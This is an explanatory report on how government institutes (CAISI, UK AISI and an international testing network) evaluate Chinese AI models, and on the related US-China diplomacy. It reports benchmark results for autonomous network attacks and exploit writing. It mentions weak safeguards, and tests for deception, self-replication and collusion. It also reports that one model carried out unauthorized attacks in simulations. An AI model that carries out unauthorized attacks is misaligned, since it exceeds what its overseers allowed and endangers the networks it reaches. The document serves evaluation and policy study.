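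About 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral, signed a voluntary code on labeling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer did, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Chinese developers must still meet the underlying duties, and signing would only have made it easier to show that they comply. Developers that publish a model's weights are exempt from some of the AI Act's duties, unless the model is among the most capable.

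The Commission could test an open-weight model as CAISI does, by downloading it, but enforcing a decision would be harder. A fine or a ban works best against a company that needs European customers, and DeepSeek has many users elsewhere. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 43 percent in Russia and between 11 and 18 percent in parts of Africa. The Commission could stop a Chinese company from selling access in Europe, but the copies that European firms had already downloaded would keep working. A rule meant to stop firms from using those copies would have to target the firms themselves.

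### Dependence on American models

In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company's Fable 5 model briefly went offline worldwide. According to Huxiu, President Emmanuel Macron of France told Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies at that month's G7 summit that if Washington could "switch off" access overnight, it would hurt both European customers' economies and the AI companies themselves. France's data protection authority had begun examining DeepSeek in January 2025, so French officials now had reason to worry about both American and Chinese suppliers.

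According to Huxiu, which cites the *Financial Times*, the incident made a deep impression on European firms, and a growing number of companies in Europe and Silicon Valley use models such as Qwen, Kimi and GLM-5.2 for some of their work. Siemens, the German engineering group, expanded its partnership with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into its product-design software. Floxy, an Estonian company, reportedly cut its costs by about 92 percent by switching to DeepSeek's V3. Price might explain much of this shift, but a downloaded model also has the advantage that no foreign government can turn it off.

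Christakis and Raj warned in January 2026 that European regulators might mainly help American competitors by constraining DeepSeek. This is plausible for the app, because someone who can't use DeepSeek will probably use ChatGPT. It is less plausible for businesses, which can download DeepSeek's weights even if the app is restricted. The Czech exception may therefore do more to preserve a choice of suppliers than its drafters intended.

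Singapore, a close American security partner, uses a Chinese model in a national project. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded research program, released a version of its Sea-Lion language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions of Sea-Lion, which is designed for Southeast Asian languages, used open models from Meta and Google. Qwen probably appealed to AI Singapore partly because Alibaba trained that generation of the model on text in 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore also kept a version based on Google's model, so it doesn't depend on a single supplier.

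Some companies use Chinese AI without having made such a deliberate choice. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about firms unknowingly adopting these models through open-source software that relies on them. These firms get the low price but have had no chance to test the model or add a filter.

Using Chinese models also creates dependence on their developers. Open-weight models go out of date within months, so a company that builds on Qwen needs Alibaba to keep publishing new versions.

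## How does testing a rival fit with a cooperative network of institutes?

CAISI also belongs to an international group of government testers. Its members include Australia, which has banned DeepSeek's products from government systems, and Singapore, whose national language model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The group works on testing methods and does not rank countries. But in July 2026, two of its members, Britain and the United States, tested a Chinese model together.

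### Ten members, without China

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, with founding it. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

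In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where they took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and Britain became the coordinator. The new name omitted the word "safety", which had been removed from CAISI's own name six months earlier. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking on 12 December, within two weeks of hosting the meeting, so it was testing a rival nation's model while working with the Network.

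### Which models the joint exercises used

The Network has published three joint testing exercises:

| Published | Subject | Models tested | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | three public benchmarks | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | one of three testers |
| June 2025 | safeguards in ten languages, hacking | Mistral Large (Mistral), Gemma 2 (Google) | none listed |
| July 2025 | AI agents | four, unnamed | none listed, but CAISI's code used |

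All three were mainly about method. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes called the first a proof of concept, and one of its benchmarks was a set of grade-school math problems.

In the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts to check whether two models' safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that the safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages, generally within 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They name the models but don't reveal which one got which scores. One of the models was made by Mistral, a French company, and France is a member, so the Network had to be tactful about judging a member's company well before anyone proposed testing a rival's.

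The third exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, along with hacking exercises. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models only by letter. The fraud and leaks tests used Model A, which was closed, and Model B, which was open-weight. Mandarin was one of the nine languages, but Model B's developer officially supported only English, French and Hindi among them, so Model B was almost certainly not Chinese. Models E and F, which did the hacking exercises, were open and could have come from any country. None of the three exercises is therefore known to have used a Chinese model, though the third may have.

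Lessons from the hacking exercises apply to tests like CAISI's. The British, European and Australian testers began with the same setup, and each varied different settings. The choice of benchmark affected success rates far more than any setting did. Model E used up its token allowance in about 81 percent of its failures on Cybench, the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. Certainty in the results rose over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so a tester short of money can stop at five.

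### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them
- choose settings that suit the purpose
- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts
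- report each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that non-specialists can follow
- state how uncertain the results are
- consider other languages and cultures.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models meet this standard fairly well. They give margins of error, and CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. The evaluations do worse on repeatability because nobody outside CAISI can run PortBench. NIST's headline figure for DeepSeek's repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives was easy to follow but came without the underlying rates.

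In July the Network (NAAIMES) published a longer guide, *Best Practice* (2026), which draws heavily on draft guidance from NIST. The guide recommends scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, but it allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out the most each can do. CAISI, for example, gave GLM-5.2 the mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends.

The guide covers only tests that software can grade automatically, mostly questions with written answers. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of AI agents and of how a model tends to behave, though it says much of its advice also applies to agents. CAISI's most disputed findings about Chinese models concern hacking, hijacking, jailbreaks and political slant, which are mostly outside that scope. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the members have agreed on how to get certain scores but not on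 what a government may conclude from them.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability, based on two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice on the target's machine. "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated company network that UK AISI had already used on GLM-5.2, tests an attack from beginning to end.

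| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten runs | 1 | none reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in that area, and clearly worse than the leading American models. The gap in code execution is too large to be luck. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 tasks, while the American models completed about half. A model that could complete 7 percent of such tasks would score zero only about one time in 20.

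The single complete network attack is harder to interpret. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 40 percent. The average of 17 steps also includes that run, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. UK AISI had found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which suggests that some steps are much harder than others.

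One success in ten is still worrying, because an attacker can try again. If the true rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so repeated attempts may be affordable with a model like Kimi K3.

A real company would be harder to attack, though. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 access to the test network at the start and built in a route for it to find. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The testers concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

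The comparison with American models also has limits. The two institutes didn't name the leading models, so readers can't use their average to work out a lag in months. The institutes also turned off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, so a member of the public could not get as much out of those models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom license, so anyone with enough computing power can now run it. For a company defending its network, Kimi K3's 32 percent may therefore be more urgent than the American models' average.

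In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, so Kimi K3 was probably at least three months behind at writing exploits. This estimate is approximate because the two assessments may have used different setups. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in the earlier assessment and 24 percent in the joint one.

The institutes reported only one finding about safeguards, that Kimi K3's did not stop the model from trying to write exploits or attack the network. They gave no refusal rate and no result for an American model with its safeguards on, so the finding can't show which country's safeguards are stronger. Britain's testers had earlier met only slightly more resistance from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

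The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general test scores would imply. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so training on those outputs would teach a model little about hacking. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber skills.

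If a lack of hacking examples did hold Moonshot back, it didn't do so for long. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's October model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. UK AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same since July, while the hacking ability of models anyone can download had increased.

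### Two ways of announcing a result

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarizes the July assessment in one sentence, which says that "Kimi K3 trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". NIST published the joint text without a statement from Lutnick, who had said in 2025 that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

Both statements say that a Chinese model trails American ones. The British statement limits this claim to cyber capability and to closed models, and it draws no conclusion about whose AI to buy. Lutnick made a general claim about national superiority and warned against foreign AI. The officials were describing different evaluations, so the results may explain part of the contrast. But the Kimi K3 gap was at least as wide as most of the gaps in the DeepSeek evaluation, so Britain could have publicized its ally's lead in similar terms.

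The joint text isn't entirely neutral. One of its charts plots separate trend lines for American and Chinese models, a comparison typical of CAISI but not of UK AISI. UK AISI's own study that month began with the benefits of open weights, such as private hosting and lower cost. Britain evidently accepted the American framing in the joint text and used its own elsewhere.

The restrained wording let readers draw different conclusions from the same figures. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the figures challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-source AI, while The Decoder found them alarming for real-world security.

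### Why Britain and America could do it together

The two institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, and by the end of that year they had published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Because their partnership began with American models, it is harder to dismiss as an anti-Chinese project.

The two institutes also shared tools. CAISI already used UK AISI's Inspect software to run its agent tests, and ExploitBench is public. Both institutes have working relationships with the American developers, whose cooperation they needed to test closed models without safeguards. Few other members of the Network are likely to have that access.

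The test's subject also made cooperation easier, because a model that can break into networks poses the same danger to a British hospital as to an American one, whatever either government thinks of China. The test had no political component, so British officials did not have to endorse a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points drawn up in Washington.

Finally, only two governments had to approve the Kimi K3 report, and they did so within a week of the model's release. The Network took more than seven months to turn its San Diego discussions into the best practice guide. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the guide was meant to last and the report was explicitly preliminary, but ten governments would struggle to agree on a report about a named company's model in a week.

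### Could rival testing damage the Network?

A government that trades with both Washington and Beijing has reason to avoid a group that grades one side's products. If the Network became associated with CAISI's evaluations, such a government might send junior staff, decline to share its data or leave. It might also start to see the Network's shared methods as tools the United States uses against its rivals, even if the methods were sound. China would have less reason to join or to accept results from those methods.

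The best evidence for this concern is the US government's own description of the Network. When the eight points came out in February 2026, UK AISI presented them as a way to build trust and help people adopt AI. A day later, NIST wrote that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for US interests. An official in Nairobi or Singapore who had agreed to points about margins of error and clear reporting could reasonably object to that description.

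However, there is little sign of damage to the Network. The July 2026 guide lists the same ten members the Network had at its founding. They adopted it after NIST's statement, even though the guide relies on NIST's guidance. Any reluctance they kept private would be hard to see from outside.

One possible sign is that UK AISI's list of publications shows no joint testing exercise since July 2025. CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese model two months later. But the United States was already not listed as a participant in the second exercise, whose report came out in the same month as Lutnick's order to test adversaries' AI. That exercise must have begun before the order, so the order can't explain the American absence. A change of priorities under the new administration is a likelier cause. The Network has also worked on written guidance since July 2025, which may have replaced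 the exercises.

China was outside the Network from the start, ten months before the DeepSeek evaluation, so rival testing doesn't explain its absence. The evaluations could make it harder for China to join later, but that depends on whether China wants to join and whether the members would admit it.

### What cooperation adds

The first reason to combine the two missions is that Chinese developers release strong models faster than CAISI can test them. The Network's members can evidently divide a large test between them. In their third exercise, three members ran the hacking tests and three others, Kenya, Canada and South Korea, helped analyze the results. The EU's AI Office was one of the three that ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

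The member institutes also have skills that CAISI lacks. Their native speakers checked the translations and graded the answers in the language exercises. Vij and colleagues found that native speakers were still needed because an AI grader missed subtle harms. CAISI could use this help to test Chinese models in Swahili or Malay.

Testers in different countries have already used the same methods without sharing a political purpose. Those in the third exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench, although no American took part. Anyone can run published code without endorsing how the American government uses its own results.

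The evidence that cooperation produces faster warnings is weaker. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out much faster than CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.2, but much of the difference is because it covered one subject instead of four. CAISI might have been just as quick if it had run the same two tests alone.

Joint testing also removes an independent check on the results. CAISI and UK AISI had reached similar results on GLM-5.2 separately, and each result made the other more believable. A joint report contains one set of results from both institutes, so a mistake in the setup would probably affect the whole report. Members could keep some of the benefit of independent checks by agreeing on the method and then running the tests separately, as the British, European and Australian testers did at the start of the third exercise.

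### Ways to combine the two missions

The simplest arrangement is the present one, in which willing governments test rivals' models in pairs without using the Network's name. On 23 July UK AISI published both the Kimi K3 assessment and its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), about the Network's meeting in Seoul. Neither text mentions the other. Members such as Singapore and Kenya did not have to approve the findings on Kimi K3, and nobody could claim that they had. The drawback is that they apparently got the warning when everyone else did. CAISI and UK AISI could send the other members an advance copy, which would take little effort and commit nobody to the conclusions.

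The Network could also share methods and leave every verdict to national governments. That is roughly its current policy, and it has kept ten governments with different interests working together. But anonymous results don't help anyone who has to act on them. A bank, for example, can't defend itself against a model identified only as "Model E". The French member institute advises evaluators to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and for whom. Most such decisions require someone to name the model.

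Shared methods would be more useful if they covered the disputed tests. The members plan to work on AI agents next. If they agreed on how to run a hijacking test, including how many attacks to try and whether to leave the provider's filters on, CAISI's results for Chinese models would be based on rules that other countries had helped write. To handle secrecy, the Canadian institute has proposed publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details and questions that developers could train on. But an agreed method wouldn't stop a government from testing only its rival's models or from describing the results as proof of its own superiority.

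Choosing models by capability deals with that problem. The members could agree, for example, to test the three strongest open-weight models released each half-year, according to a public ranking. In 2026 most of these would have been Chinese, so CAISI would have got much the same information. But an American or French model would be tested on the same terms as soon as it was strong enough. CAISI could still use the scores to calculate, under its own name, how far China is behind the United States.

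UK AISI already works in a similar way, and it publishes unwelcome findings about American models too. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Reports like that one give a Chinese reader more reason to believe AISI's figures on Kimi.

Choosing models by capability suits tests of hacking or biological risk better than tests of political slant. A weak model that millions of people use can spread propaganda as effectively as a strong one, so to test for slant the members would have to choose models by popularity. They would also have to agree on whose official positions to test for. Some members would probably refuse to take part, and CAISI would have to continue that work alone or drop it. Its 2026 reports suggest it may already have dropped it.

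## How has China responded, and does it test foreign models?

In its most detailed public statements, China seems to be responding to the charge that Chinese companies copied American models, rather than to CAISI's test results. China has no single agency that does CAISI's job, but one of its leading laboratories has tested American models for dangerous abilities. The two governments have been setting up talks on AI since May 2026, and American officials expect the talks to include an exchange of testing methods.

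### Replies to the tests

In July 2025, Reuters reported that the State and Commerce Departments were grading Chinese models for political slant. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China was building its own system of AI governance that balances development and security, but it did not discuss the grades. It was apparently defending the rules that produce the slant rather than denying that the slant exists.

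State media have pointed to more flattering measurements. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) cited unnamed "evaluations" that put Kimi K3 close to the world's leading closed models in overall intelligence. The next day, 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was far behind those models at hacking. Both claims could be true, because general tests and hacking tests measure different skills.

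Developers publish their own scores when they release a model, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro. These scores come out before CAISI's, so they aren't a response to its findings, but they give Chinese readers a competing set of figures.

### Replies to the distillation charge

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July 2026, after American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese developers. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard. The ministry claimed that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and it cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

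The ministry gave no evidence for its own claim about American companies, but it made one argument that outsiders can examine. It said the accusers had ignored how little time passes between the release of a leading American model and a comparable Chinese one, presumably meaning that the gap is too short for copying.

The argument is somewhat persuasive against the charge that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out, and withdrew it for part of that time, though a developer could still have used its outputs late in training. The argument is much weaker against the American intelligence agencies' broader accusation of copying since 2024.

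It also gives Beijing a stake in how the capability lag is measured, because a short lag helps the ministry's case and a long one helps Washington's. If Chinese models are four to eight months behind, as CAISI's estimates suggest, their developers have plenty of time to copy.

When the agencies named six Chinese companies in September, China's Foreign Ministry responded within a day. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. Mao did not address the allegations against each company or dispute the agencies' account of how the requests were routed. As far as The Next Web knew, the companies had not publicly rebutted those details either. Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month, so neither government had much to gain from a detailed argument.

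Some state media have treated American alarm as a sign of China's progress. According to Asia Times, a Global Times commentary of 26 July said that Moonshot's and Zhipu's models were now competing directly with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and that "The United States' panic makes sense". By that reasoning, the Chinese government would welcome CAISI's high ranking of GLM-5.2.

### Who tests AI models in China?

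The Asia Society, a New York organization that studies relations with Asia, has published the most complete description of China's testing bodies, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. It concludes that China has no government body with both the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit, is a network of existing institutions rather than an equivalent of CAISI. Its members include Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its backers include the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao. The network does not test models itself, but several of its members do.

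The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in publishing a method. In July 2025 it issued a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. It then applied the framework to American and Chinese models in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The researchers set two thresholds for each danger. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for tighter controls, and crossing the red line means developers should suspend the model's development or release.

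No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for carrying out AI research without human control. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These results are from mid-2025, so they don't cover models such as Mythos or GLM-5.3, which are much better at hacking.

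The laboratory and CAISI both test for hacking and biological misuse, but each also covers subjects the other leaves out. The Shanghai report examined deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models include agent hijacking, cost, adoption and political bias. CAISI reports how far China is behind the United States, while the Shanghai laboratory reports which danger zone a model is in. Fixed thresholds like these zones are more useful to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, and less useful to politicians who want to boast.

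A bigger difference is that CAISI can download the strongest Chinese models, while a Chinese laboratory that wants to test Claude depends on Anthropic for access. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the company's Mythos model. About 150 organizations in 15 countries were using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but none was Chinese. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model. According to the Asia Society, people in Washington can easily read that argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

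China's official testing mainly covers AI services offered in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires security assessments from developers of large language models before it clears their services. Its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Chinese developers can therefore face conflicting political checks from two governments, since an answer that repeats the party's position on Taiwan helps a model in China but counts against it in CAISI's bias test.

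If other Chinese agencies test American models, they may not publish the results. The Asia Society describes military units that track commercial AI breakthroughs and send assessments to their superiors. China's intelligence ministry is also interested in the subject. China's published work, like CAISI's, may be only part of what it does.

China's closest official counterpart to CAISI's list of dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025. It covers cyberattacks, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, and it includes a system for grading risks. It doesn't single out American models, as far as the Asia Society's account shows.

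### What Z.ai and Moonshot did about hacking

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained it to do this in controlled environments. Axios reports that the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, only selected security partners would get access.

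This was four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, but Axios does not connect the two. Z.ai's own results were reason enough for caution, because the company reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A two-week delay helps if defenders use it to fix software. Z.ai claimed its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The delay does less to prevent misuse, since Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. Outside testers could also use such a delay to warn the public, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights were due.

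Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's October 2026 article "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills", this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

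Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal, because an attacker would need suitable data and more training. But the modest drop suggests that much of the skill needed to attack software comes from a general understanding of software, which any good coding model must have. In December, UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks, which also suggests that it retained a great deal of hacking ability.

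Besides the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot had commercial, legal and diplomatic reasons to look responsible. The Next Web's report doesn't show which of these mattered. Unlike Z.ai, Moonshot did not deliberately train for hacking skill, so the two companies seem to be making their own decisions about the same risk.

Beijing might eventually decide for Chinese developers whether to release their most capable models. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thought China might come to regard those models as "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (quoted in Shen, 2026).

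### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute this to Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society says both sides sent diplomats and generalists. On either account, the talks did not bring together two teams who evaluate models. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

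Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May, but the White House made no formal announcement at first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping advanced models away from "non-state actors". But Trump said it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

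The first round of AI talks was due before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who expected the two sides to agree on little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The meeting on 20 September was mainly about trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, at the end of a report on economic talks in New York between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Both governments seem to have counted this meeting as a round, since they later called the session planned for November the "next" one.

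At the September summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be or what each side would disclose. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating.

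The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" and did not mention the new name.

On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning when the first session of the new dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported.

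Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They differed on regulation, with Trump warning that it could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. As Bessent described it, this extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other major military operations.

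Neither government appears to have published an account of the November dialogue session. It may have taken place without publicity or as part of the summit, or it may have been postponed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Could the two countries share tests?

Bessent came closest to an official proposal in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two governments expected to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country would presumably keep testing its own companies' models and tell the other how it does so. He did not suggest that either should test the other's models or share the results.

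MacCarthy and Schonander had argued for something similar in July, for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They want experts to exchange testing protocols and methods of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Neither country would have to trade concessions. The talks would exclude chip export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing weights, since a dispute over any of these could end the exchange.

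Hacking may be the hardest subject to discuss, though it is the obvious one because both countries' testers already work on it. The Asia Society notes that Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and the distillation dispute have made the subject especially sensitive. The group thinks nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be a better starting point, since neither government wants other groups to get help with such weapons. On nuclear risks, however, the US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting, which would limit what it could show Chinese officials.

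CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could test models together without solving the problem of access. Each could download the same two open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and run the same public benchmark on both. If their scores differed, they could look for the cause in their settings, as the members of the Network did in their joint hacking exercise. Neither side would have to reveal private questions or give access to a closed model. The exercise would not assess the strongest American systems, but it would show whether the two laboratories can trust each other's measurements.

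They would still need permission from governments that have not settled who should represent them. The Asia Society calls CAISI indispensable for discussing model evaluation but "politically awkward" as a diplomatic counterpart, because it also publishes assessments of Chinese models that are sometimes politicized. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days. China's CnAISDA is a network without official authority, and one of its members with testing skills, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List.

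### Common facts or moves in a contest?

One argument for testing a rival's models in public is that the results give both governments the same facts. China's Commerce Ministry complained in July that Washington's distillation accusations lacked evidence. By contrast, a Chinese laboratory can check a hacking score if it has the same weights and the benchmark is public. The results also matter to China's security, since criminals can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese targets too. A Chinese regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a model's weights could use CAISI's figures, though there is no public sign that any has.

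The opposing argument is that Beijing will see the tests as part of its rivalry with the United States, however well they are done. Lutnick gave it good reason to in 2025, when he presented the DeepSeek results as a victory over "adversary AI". The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China could also object that joint tests with allies are exclusive. On 16 November, Mao Ning said countries should not form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. She was answering a question about a declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, not about model tests, but China is also outside the Network.

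Events since May don't support the strongest version of either argument. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, a week before Xi's visit, and Washington had threatened sanctions and accused six Chinese companies of copying. The two leaders still agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, so publishing tests of a rival evidently does not prevent talks. But the talks have not yet led to any known exchange of test results, so CAISI's reports have apparently not given the two governments much common ground.

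Whether Chinese experts accept a test result probably depends more on how the test is designed and announced than on the fact that a rival ran it. An expert could accept a narrow finding, such as how many of 41 browser flaws a model can exploit, while rejecting what an American official says about it. The same expert would be much less likely to accept a score for agreement with Communist Party talking points, because the dispute is about the list of talking points itself.

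It would also help if CAISI published comparable findings about American models. Instead, administration officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause publishing model evaluations, and those it published in July and September were of Chinese models. The Asia Society adds that CAISI's officials have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety researchers, who are best placed to repeat its tests.
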